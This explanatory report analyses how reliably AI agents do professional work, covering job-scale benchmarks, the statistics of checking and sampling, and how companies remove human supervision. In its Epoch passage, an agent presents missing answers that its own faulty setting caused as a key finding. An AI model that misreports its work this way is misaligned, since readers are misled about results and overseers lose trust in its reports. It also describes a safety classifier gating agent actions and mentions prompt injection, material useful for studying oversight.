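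The shop can then relax supervision in steps as the record grows, as Utah has done with AI prescriptions and Waymo with driverless cars. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that some systems could meet a less strict requirement when they first enter service, if people openly treated this as a decision about acceptable risk. The shop can't use this method to learn the rate of failures that are too severe to happen even once, so it has to limit the damage they could do before the agent starts.

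## Tests on whole jobs

An agent's record on refunds doesn't reliably predict how well it would run a whole department, which involves noticing what needs doing, finding out the company's rules and judging when work is good enough to send. Several groups now test agents on work that is closer to a whole job. One of them, the research organisation Epoch AI, argued in February 2026 that existing tests of economically valuable work used tasks "too self-contained to indicate full automation". In October it tested agents on its own staff's work.

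### Epoch's own work

Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

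Epoch scored the results against a rubric, a list of what it would expect from an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. If an employee had submitted the same work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision in every case.

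Most failed runs on Thinkingbox looked finished, including one in which GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on the length of each model's output so low that 22% of the experiment's runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' capabilities. Someone who read only the conclusions would have been misled about those models, and would have had to look at the experiment's individual runs to discover the mistake.

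Fable 5.1 failed more visibly on a design task. Epoch gave it many examples of the house style and asked for a graphic. It produced a chart with too much information, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. An editor can reject a cluttered chart in a few seconds, but checking the experiment takes real work. A company could therefore let AI make charts, with a quick look at each result, long before it lets AI run experiments.

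Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The 65% average therefore covers only work that agents still get wrong. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks as agents master them, the average could stay the same while agents take over more of the work.

A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested those two models and four others on Epoch's tasks. None met the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability.

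Epoch has also tested agents on an entire research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes asking agents to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. The comparison is demanding because the published technique came from a project that worked, and many human researchers with the same brief might not have matched it either.

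### A simulated working day

ORGWorld tests whether an agent can get through a nine-hour day at a simulated company. It includes 56 companies, each with nine workplace systems, a 29-document handbook and 15 simulated colleagues, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). The agent answers routine requests by following the company's procedures and works with colleagues on a project involving several departments. New tasks can arrive during the day, and the agent has to fit them in without neglecting its existing work.

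The agent passes a day only if it meets every responsibility and does nothing prohibited. Software checks both conditions. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 69.6% of the days, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.4%, and 13 of the 18 models passed fewer than 20%.

The top two scores, from Fable 5.2 and Gemini, correspond to success on 39 and 31 of the 56 days. If each model tried each day once, Fable 5.2's true success rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 80%, and its lead over Gemini could be luck. The gap between these two models and the bottom 13 is far too large to be luck.

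ORGWorld's standard suits unsupervised work because one prohibited action is enough to fail a day. It is also strict, and human employees would fail some of these days too. If a day consisted of 20 independent duties, an agent would need to get 98.2% of them right to pass 69.6% of days. An employer may care more about longer periods, and an agent with a 69.6% chance of passing each day would get through a five-day week without a failed day only about 16% of the time. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the failures are.

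The simulated colleagues make the test easier to repeat but less like an office. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which presents a similar test, notes that ORGWorld's colleagues follow scripts that its designers wrote. Real colleagues also make demands that no designer thought of.

A scripted colleague can help a test catch mistakes that don't show up in the finished work. In one *CoworkerBench* task, the agent plays a financial analyst who has to deliver slides for a board meeting by 16:00. At 09:45 a colleague presses it to answer a loaded question, and if it replies "Most likely yes", it fails one of the task's nine checks.

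### Projects that professionals have already done

Other tests use finished professional projects. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, including law, finance, engineering and animation. More than 250 experts helped to build it, submitting projects that had taken them days or weeks. Moving a running cheetah into footage of another race is a large enough task, because the agent has to track the animal, cut it out, place it in the new scene and match the colours. Applying a colour filter to a video would be too small.

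The agent has five hours to work on a virtual computer with professional software. In most cases, a program compares the result with a reference that the agent can't see. The pass rate is the share of tasks that earn full credit, while the average score also includes partial credit. Many tasks have a minimum condition that the agent must meet to get any credit. For example, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if the tool would collide with something, however accurate the rest of the design is.

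The need for automatic grading also limits which tasks the benchmark can include. It excludes "Design an RPG game with monsters", because a program has nothing to compare the result with, but allows a request to reproduce an existing game. Much professional work is more like the first request. The benchmark therefore covers only the parts of a job whose results a program can check, and an agent's pass rate on the whole job could well be lower.

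When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best agent was OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. It passed 24.0% of the public tasks and none of the 38 hardest. No other agent passed more than one of those 38. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the latest leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, with a pass rate of 45.9% and an average score of 77.4%. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra aren't on that leaderboard.

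The Remote Labor Index uses projects from the freelance marketplace Upwork. People judge the results, so it can include work with no single right answer. According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article, the best agent of the GPT-5 generation completed 2.5% of 240 projects to an acceptable standard, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. About 46% of the failures were below professional quality, and 36% were incomplete or in unusable files. GPT-5 is from 2025, so current agents would very probably do better.

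Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) designed the benchmark in *GDPx* to cover only fields where they expect the most advanced AI to be worth the most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. They think it is a mistake to spread a test across the whole economy. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 206 tasks from 14 specialist data providers. The best model scored 12% when the benchmark came out in early November, and GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead later that month.

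### How fast the scores have moved

Scores on Agents' Last Exam have risen quickly, partly because the tasks changed. On the first version, the best pass rate rose from 24.0% in June to 38.2%, which Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* lists for Claude Opus 5.5. With the same software and effort setting, that model passes 43.4% of the 122 public tasks in version 1.1, so the new tasks seem about five points easier for it. If they are also five points easier for Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the best pass rate on version 1.1, the real gain over roughly five months is about 17 points rather than 22.

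It is easy to mistake a change of measure for progress. According to LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam* page, Google reported a pass rate of 39.5% for Gemini 4 Argon in October and an average score of 75.8% for a newer model in November. Argon's average score on Snorkel AI's leaderboard is 69%, so the like-for-like improvement is closer to seven points than to the 36 points between Google's two figures. LLM Reference makes this kind of mistake itself. It shows a rise of 32.6 points between 23 October and 18 November, which is exactly the difference between Kimi K3.1 Pro's 43.2%, apparently a pass rate, and Google's 75.8%.

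Simulated offices also provide some evidence of progress. In *TheAgentCompany*, an earlier test that simulates a small software company, the best agent completed 30% of individual tasks without help. ORGWorld requires agents to get a whole day right, and Fable 5.2 does so at more than twice that rate. The two tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but an agent that completed only 30% of single tasks probably couldn't pass most ORGWorld days.

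### When work passes but nobody would accept it

Work that passes automatic grading may still be unacceptable to the people who need it. METR tested this for software in 2025 by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing code that METR reviewed was ready to use without changes. Its problems included missing tests, poor formatting and low overall quality.

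In 2026 METR asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review AI-written code that had passed the tests in SWE-bench. They would have rejected roughly half of it, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and maintainers may accept more code from newer ones.

If the gap were as large on Agents' Last Exam, Gemini 4 Carbon's 45.9% pass rate would mean only about 23% of its work was acceptable. The gap may well be smaller there, because comparing a part's dimensions with a reference covers more of what a client wants than a few software tests do. Strict checks can also fail work a client would have been happy with. A company can measure the gap for its own work by having the people who use the results review a sample of those that passed.

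### What the tests agree on

The best scores range from 12% on GDPx to 69.6% on ORGWorld, and the choice of tasks probably explains much of that range. The top model also varies, partly because the tests cover different sets of models. Fable 5.2 leads on ORGWorld, GPT-6.2 Astra on GDPx and Gemini 4 Carbon on Agents' Last Exam. Snorkel AI's site lists other business tests with different leaders again, and top scores from 15.8% for building financial models in spreadsheets to 46.0% for legal work. A company can't tell from a general ranking which agent will do its work best.

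The tests all show that agents can do a good deal of professional work but can't yet take over a whole job and get it right consistently. Epoch's results also show that agents do better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that calls for judgement.

These tests can show that an agent isn't ready, but they are too small to show that one is. By the zero-failure rule, an agent that met Epoch's standard on all 11 tasks could still fail up to 24% of similar tasks. The phone-case seller needed 17 error-free trials before dropping checks on $15 refunds, so 11 wouldn't be enough even for that. A perfect score on ORGWorld's 56 days would still allow a failure rate of up to 5.2% on similar work, and a perfect score on the 122 tasks of Agents' Last Exam would allow up to 2.4%.

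### What partial credit is worth

An agent can average 65% on the rubric without being able to do two-thirds of the job. If it got full credit on 65 tasks out of 100 and nothing on the rest, a company could hand over those 65, as with the steady agent. But it could also get 65% on every task and finish none of them properly. Epoch's findings are closer to the second case, since Epoch would have sent back all the work it graded.

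Agents' Last Exam reports both measures, which makes it possible to work out the average credit on failed tasks. If passed tasks count as 100%, this is

(average score − pass rate) / (1 − pass rate)

| Model, on version 1.1 | Pass rate | Average score | Average score on failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% | 58% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% | 50% |
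| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 48.4% | 26% |

Gemini 4 Carbon's failures are much closer to being right than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. This is valuable if a person will finish the work. Suppose a task takes an expert ten hours, reviewing a draft takes two, and repair time is proportional to the missing credit. A draft that scores 26% then takes 9.4 hours to review and fix, which saves almost no time. A draft that scores 58% takes 6.2 hours.

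Without a reviewer, the company gets defective work in both cases. It may be worse off with the better draft, because a nearly correct result is harder to recognise as a failure, as with the stronger models' programs in Iyengar's data.

The time needed to repair work isn't really proportional to the credit it lost, either. The text limit in GPT-6 Astra's experiment was a single setting, but correcting it would have meant rerunning at least the affected part of the experiment and rewriting a main conclusion. A rubric that counts such an error as one item among many makes the work look more usable than it is. Agents' Last Exam addresses this in some tasks with minimum conditions, which give no credit if an essential requirement fails.

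The cost of running an agent can also mislead, because it leaves out the cost of checking the work. Snorkel AI estimates that Opus 5.5's attempt at 147 tasks on the first version cost $1,340, or about $9 a task. It passed about 56, so each fully correct result cost around $24, which is very little for work that takes an expert days. But the company would still have to find those 56 among the 147, and paying experts to do that could easily cost more than running the agent.

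A company can make better use of partial credit in deciding what to delegate if it looks at the score for each rubric item. Hong and colleagues found that agents could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. A research group could let an agent draft the list of directions and have its own staff design the experiments.

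## Why broad delegation may lag behind narrow use

If a company's agents do only part of a job well, it can hand over that part and keep people on the rest. How soon it can hand over the whole job depends on why the rest is harder for agents and whether that difficulty will last.

### One task in twenty

Suppose a customer service role consists of 1,000 tasks a week. An agent gets 99.9% of the 950 routine tasks right but only 60% of the other 50. Its success rate for the whole role is

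0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 97.9%

The agent would therefore fail about 21 tasks a week, 20 of them among the 50 hard ones. Perfecting the routine work would raise the overall success rate only to 98.0%. To reach 99%, the agent would have to get 82% of the hard tasks right. To reach 99.9%, it would have to do as well on them as it already does on the routine ones.

Suppose a failure costs $400, and a $4 check catches 80% of failures. Checking then saves money only if the agent succeeds less than 98.75% of the time. The agent in this example exceeds that rate on routine tasks but not on the role as a whole.

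| What the supervisor checks | Weekly cost of checks | Weekly cost of uncaught failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $8,380 | $8,380 |
| Everything | $4,000 | $1,676 | $5,676 |
| Only the 50 hard tasks | $200 | $1,980 | $2,180 |

A supervisor who can't tell which of 1,000 tasks are hard has to check them all. A company that delegates only routine tasks has already separated them from the hard ones, so it can stop checking much sooner.

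Imperfect sorting can be enough. If the supervisor spots 90% of the hard tasks and wrongly holds back 5% of the routine ones, the agent gets 99.7% of the remaining tasks right. Spotting only half of the hard tasks would still give a rate of 98.8%, just above break-even.

Sorting can also be easy when the types of task are clearly different. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates that, between August and mid-October, its own researchers' agents succeeded without human help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. It is much harder to sort tasks that look routine but are not, such as a refund request whose last line mentions a lawyer, and the agent's own confidence is a poor guide to those. A broad role also brings unforeseen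 tasks that have no category yet.

### Training where a program can check the answer

AI developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training reinforces whatever led to success. This requires a way to tell which attempts succeeded. A program can do that easily for code and mathematics. But if the task is to choose a research direction, it may take months to find out whether the choice was good, and people may still disagree.

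If ease of checking matters as much as it seems to, agents should do best on tasks where success is easy to verify. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes roughly that pattern inside AI companies. When progress was easy to verify, as in rebuilding an existing program, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker when a task required strategic judgement.

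The contrast can appear within a single model. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no previously tested public model had solved. But on an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Mythos 5.2 was a further substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, yet METR (2026) still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

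In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest tests of public models, which included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. (The same article says that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. That is hard to square with METR's own rating, which is the better guide.)

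In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The arguments may come from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated arguments that METR (2026) also used to test Opus 5.5.

OpenAI reported a similar gap that month. Its models did worse on work that its employees assigned them than on METR's original tasks, which were easier to do and to check. Its agents succeeded without help 46% of the time in October on jobs that would take a person two to four hours. Yet early in the year, Claude Opus 4.6 already completed about half of the 12-hour tasks in METR's set.

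The feedback argument doesn't explain all of OpenAI's figures. A program can test code for running models fairly easily, by measuring its speed and comparing its output. Yet agents succeeded at writing such code far less often than at watching training runs, where deciding what counts as a problem can take judgement. The coding tasks may have been harder, or may have required more knowledge of OpenAI's own systems.

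*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* also found little support for simple explanations of why agents are unusually strong on some of METR's software tasks. Its author still thinks agents' abilities really are uneven, and probably more so outside that set of tasks. A program can grade every task in the set, so the analysis couldn't compare these tasks with work that only people can judge.

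A shortage of automatic checks may slow progress without stopping it. People can score work too, and METR's ratings for evaluation design rose a good deal in one year. Developers can also buy more training tasks, and *How to game the METR plot* names Scale, Mercor and Surge as possible suppliers. But developers will probably favor tasks that train common, well-defined work, because many customers will pay for it, so buying tasks may help narrow delegation first.

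### What nobody wrote down

Suppose a shop's managers decide on Tuesday that, until the holidays are over, keeping customers matters more than saving money. The clerks hear about it over lunch and start approving borderline refunds. An agent that still has Monday's instructions keeps refusing them, and each refusal looks correct under the written policy.

Benchmarks mostly leave out this kind of difficulty. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that benchmark tasks are usually well defined and self-contained, unlike much human work. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* notes that METR's human testers had no more context than the agents. The comparison therefore leaves out the advantage that context gives people in their own jobs.

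Missing context can be hard to distinguish from poor judgement. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), an entrepreneurship professor, describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously difficult literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Checks of the result found no major errors, but the first version was a joyless website with tests, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it but didn't identify any itself. Mollick isn't sure whether the model lacked taste or the instructions were too vague. Either way, someone had to review the work before it was fit to publish.

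But a company can give an agent more context. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's internal research systems. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with such problems, but attendance has fallen so much that one team stopped. An outsider wouldn't know these systems, so the agents presumably learned what they needed from code and documents.

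This evidence is anecdotal, and it concerns knowledge that is mostly in files. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents write. Researchers may prefer to keep that work for themselves, so this doesn't prove that agents would plan badly. Knowing how to deal with other people is even harder to put in a file. Mollick excludes dealing with people from the article's definition of human-level AI, which also leaves out most actual jobs.

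### A record spread thin

Showing a 99% success rate takes 299 error-free trials, which an agent that handles 1,000 refunds a week can complete in about two days. A general agent that does 1,000 tasks a week, split equally among 100 kinds, does only ten of each. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Collecting 299 results for every kind would take 30 weeks, and for a task that comes up once a month it would take 25 years. Even in 30 weeks, the company may well have switched to a new model and have to start again.

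A company doesn't always need a separate success rate for each kind of task. If it wants only the average for the role, 299 tasks drawn at random from the whole mix are as informative about that average as 299 refunds are about refunds. The average is good enough when every failure costs about $15, but not when failing at one rare kind of task, such as answering a legal threat, could cost far more.

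Results on one kind of task may also help predict results on another, because the same model does both. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, which would make little sense unless scores on different tasks tended to rise together. A supplier could also pool records from thousands of customers and learn about rare tasks much faster than any one customer could. But OpenAI's agents did far better at watching training runs than at writing code to run models, so a good record on one kind of work can be a very poor guide to another.

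### Why the lag may be short or not matter much

A new general model can improve performance on many kinds of tasks at once, so developers don't have to build a separate model for each. Besides the Auden course, Mollick had Fable 5.2 turn a small keyboard into a game console, and it succeeded on the first try. It also screened 22 business ideas and produced a plan that would have impressed Mollick if it had come from a team of MBA students. Mollick did not test whether the model could run the business, but suspects that a few hours of human work a week would be enough for a real attempt.

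Progress may also be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (as summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The uncertainty range was 1.3 to 3 times, and METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't fully assess this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

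Progress has often outpaced cautious forecasts. In January 2026, when the leading model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours on METR's software tasks, Cotra predicted that the best would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of a stall, but it doesn't rebut the feedback argument, because a program can grade METR's tasks.

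OpenAI's figures for real work are more relevant. Between March and October, agents' success rate without human help doubled on two-to-four-hour tasks and more than doubled on four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave them, so the figures don't isolate the improvement in the models.

Companies can also get much of the benefit without delegating a whole role. They can send each kind of task to whichever agent does it best and divide the work differently among their staff. Suppose ten people each do the 1,000-task role from the earlier example, and a hard task takes five times as long as a routine one. If agents take all the routine tasks, about two people can do the hard tasks from all ten roles.

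This depends on being able to sort the tasks. OpenAI also expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. A company that divides its work this way can therefore save a lot early and then find further savings much harder.

### The march of nines

People often express reliability as a number of nines: 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Going from 90% to 99% means removing nine out of ten remaining failures. The "march of nines" is the argument that each further nine takes as much work as the last, and Rabanser and colleagues expect roughly this. Gorman (2026) makes the same argument from experience with high-integrity software in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, but doesn't use the name.

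Gorman also describes perfect reliability as a wall, with effort rising exponentially as a team approaches it. That doesn't follow from equal costs per nine. If every nine cost the same, four nines (99.99%) would cost only twice as much as two (99%), and a developer with a growing budget could probably afford them.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough test of how long it takes to add a nine of reliability. The table shows the pace by both failure rate and odds of success (successes divided by failures).

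| Human time for the task | Success in March | Success in October | Months per tenfold cut in failures | Months per tenfold rise in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 45 | 15 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 55 | 13 |

When success rates are low, the failure rate makes progress look slow, since an agent that goes from 1% success to 50% has only about halved its failures. The odds of success are a better measure in that range, and above 90% success the two measures nearly agree. If the odds kept rising at the same pace, each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would take 13 to 15 months, which fits the 10 to 18 months implied by METR's time horizons. But all of OpenAI's rates are below 50%, so they are weak evidence of whether the pace would hold between 99% and 99.9%.

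Other evidence suggests that the effort needed to add a nine of reliability, a tenfold cut in failures, varies enormously. At the rate of improvement in the military control system that Littlewood and Strigini described, each tenfold cut would take more than 60 times as much testing. In the million-step puzzle that Meyerson and colleagues solved, by contrast, requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote could cut the chance of a wrong step about a thousandfold, or three nines, for a few more cheap requests.

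Some narrow tasks suit voting as well as that puzzle did, but few whole roles do. In the 1,000-task role, the routine work is already 99.9% reliable while the hard tasks are below 90%, so the reliability of each would have to be improved separately.

### Telling a stall from a delay

Pass rates alone can't show whether progress on judgement has stopped. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* explains that if every new model's research ideas fall short of what a researcher would accept, there can seem to be no progress even though each model gets closer. The pass rate then jumps when a model's ideas become good enough to accept.

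A growing gap between benchmarks and real work doesn't show that progress on real work has stalled either. Naam argues that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. But suppose that horizons double every four months on benchmarks and every eight months on real work. Real work would lag benchmarks by a growing delay, and after two years the ratio between the two horizons would be eight times as large. Agents would also be able to do real jobs eight times as long as before.

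To tell a delay from a lasting stall, a company could keep a fixed set of old assignments that call for judgement and run each new model on them. People would mark the results on a graded scale without knowing which model produced them. Keeping the assignments fixed avoids OpenAI's problem, where researchers may hide agents' improvement by giving them harder work as they improve. Rising marks would suggest a delay, even if none of the work was good enough to use yet. If marks stayed flat through several generations of models while scores on checkable tasks kept rising, that would suggest a lasting stall.

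METR's ratings for evaluation design so far suggest that broad delegation will lag behind narrow use, but they cover only one kind of task over one year. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

The company should also count how often people have to step in. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. If new models produced better work on the same assignments but needed just as much steering, they would be more capable but no closer to working unsupervised.

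## How supervision is being removed in practice

Many people already let agents work without approving each step. The best data on this come from coding agents, because their developers can see how customers use them.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models. At the time, Claude Code asked permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from the user's request until the agent stops.)

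Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but users don't always interrupt to catch a mistake. In about a third of interruptions they supplied missing context or corrections, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The experienced users may also have been more trusting from the start. The approval data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

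Most unattended runs are short. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in the autumn. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses data from companies that track their engineers' work with Jellyfish's software, found that the longest one in a thousand runs lasted at least 94 minutes. In 83% of those runs, a person was active for at most 30% of the time. But a long run doesn't always contain much work. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish.

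Some people now run more agents than they can watch. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) measured how long OpenAI employees' Codex agents worked in a day. The median was 2.5 hours, and the 99th percentile was about 71 hours, or about nine hours of agent work for every hour of an eight-hour day. Outside OpenAI, about two-thirds of users never had two agents working at once during the week of the study.

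Users are also delegating longer tasks. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of a sample of individual Codex users had delegated at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. An AI model estimated the task lengths, and the sample was 0.1% of the individual users who let OpenAI train on their requests. The figure is based on requests, so it doesn't measure how many of the tasks succeeded.

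### Automatic approval

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making automatic approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. Software called a classifier now checks each action so that the user doesn't have to. It blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and allows the rest. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

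Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that users were approving 97% of permission prompts, which suggested that many had stopped reading them. To test this, Anthropic paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

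Keeping the human as a second check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. Anthropic also benefits when customers let its agent run longer. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that the classifier is better than constant prompts but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. Willison also wants independent confirmation that the classifier resists prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

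Companies are also removing supervision from consumer agents that handle email and shopping. OpenAI's Dots can send messages and make purchases through any account a user connects. On 2 December, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Meta's rival agent, Muse, had more than 10 million users in the US and Canada within a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). If each user's agent made one bad purchase a year, there would be about 27,000 a day.

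### Why usage is weak evidence of reliability

People often rely on machines too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, called excessive reliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse", which often follows false alarms. John Lee and Katrina See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, argued that trust should match what a machine can do and distinguish between the tasks it does well and badly. An auditor who trusted an agent equally on every task would probably trust it too little on journal-entry checks and too much on revenue audits.

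In February 2026, Anthropic argued that agents could handle more autonomy than users gave them. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks from Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, however, people approved dangerous commands. Both findings can be true, because someone can refuse to give an agent a job it would do well and still approve every prompt on a smaller job without checking it.

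The attention people pay also depends on what they are judging, and an agent's plan is easier to disagree with than one command out of hundreds. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work.

Default settings also affect usage. When Anthropic changed its default, many new sessions began running without approval prompts, and this would have happened even if the agent had become less reliable.

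Finally, usage reflects how easily mistakes can be fixed. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the customers' agent actions in Anthropic's February study, and developers can usually undo a bad change. Only 0.8% of all the actions appeared irreversible. Developers who stop checking may be making a sensible choice for their own work, but a jeweller can't infer much from it about leaving an agent alone with $4,000 refunds.

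### Removing supervision in stages

A company can collect better evidence by removing supervision gradually. In a silent trial, the agent works on real cases but its answers have no effect, and people do the job as usual.

| Stage | Who decides | What happens to the agent's mistakes | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | A person who hasn't seen the agent's answer | They have no effect | How often the agent matches an independent decision |
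| Approval of every case | A person who has seen the agent's answer | The person can stop them | How often people accept the agent's work |
| Review of every case afterwards | The agent | They take effect, but a reviewer can find them later | How the agent does when nobody can step in first |
| Sampling | The agent | They take effect, and most go unseen | Whether the error rate has changed much |

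A silent trial gives the cleanest comparison, because the person can't defer to an answer they haven't seen. But it saves no labour and can't fully test work in which the agent has to talk to the customer. For example, if a refund agent would have asked the customer for a photograph, nobody knows what the photograph would have shown.

Once people start approving cases, the company has to keep the agent's raw success rate separate from the corrected rate that customers see. Azevedo argues that the company should use only the raw rate to decide how much authority an agent gets. In one example, an agent is right 66.7% of the time and its reviewer catches 70% of the errors, so 90% of the delivered work is right and the agent appears 35% more accurate than it is.

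The corrected rate can even improve while the agent gets worse. Suppose a refund agent's raw success rate falls from 92% to 85%, but the clerks notice more problems and start catching 90% of failures instead of 80%. The corrected rate rises from 98.4% to 98.5%. A manager who saw only the corrected rate might decide to relax supervision.

Azevedo also gives a formula for how much work people must review to reach a quality target:

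share to review = (target − raw success rate) / ((1 − raw success rate) × catch rate)

If the shop wants 98% of refunds to be right and its clerks catch 80% of the failures they review, they need to review 94% of the refunds from an agent that gets 92% right on its own. If the agent gets 97% right, they need to review only 42%, and at 98% they can stop reviewing.

Approval rates can't replace the raw rate. Suppose clerks approve 97% of refunds and the 3% they reject are all wrong, but they are as inattentive as Anthropic's testers and catch only 13.6% of the wrong ones. The agent is then wrong about 22% of the time. To measure the raw rate, the shop should save the agent's original answers and have someone grade a random sample without seeing what the clerks decided.

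### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah is removing supervision of AI medical prescriptions in stages. In October 2026 it approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

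If 100 prescriptions contain no errors, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3%. If the true rate were 3%, about 12 of the next 400 patients would receive a wrong prescription before a physician reviewed it. That may be acceptable for a skin cream but would not be for a blood thinner.

Five hundred prescriptions without an error would lower the limit to about 0.6%. This is much stronger evidence, since an AI that made mistakes with 1% of patients would have a 37% chance of making none with 100 patients, but less than a 1% chance with 500. It is still weak evidence about unusual patients. If one patient in 100 has a condition that makes the standard treatment unsafe, the first 500 will include about five of them. Getting all five right is compatible with an error rate of up to 45% in that group.

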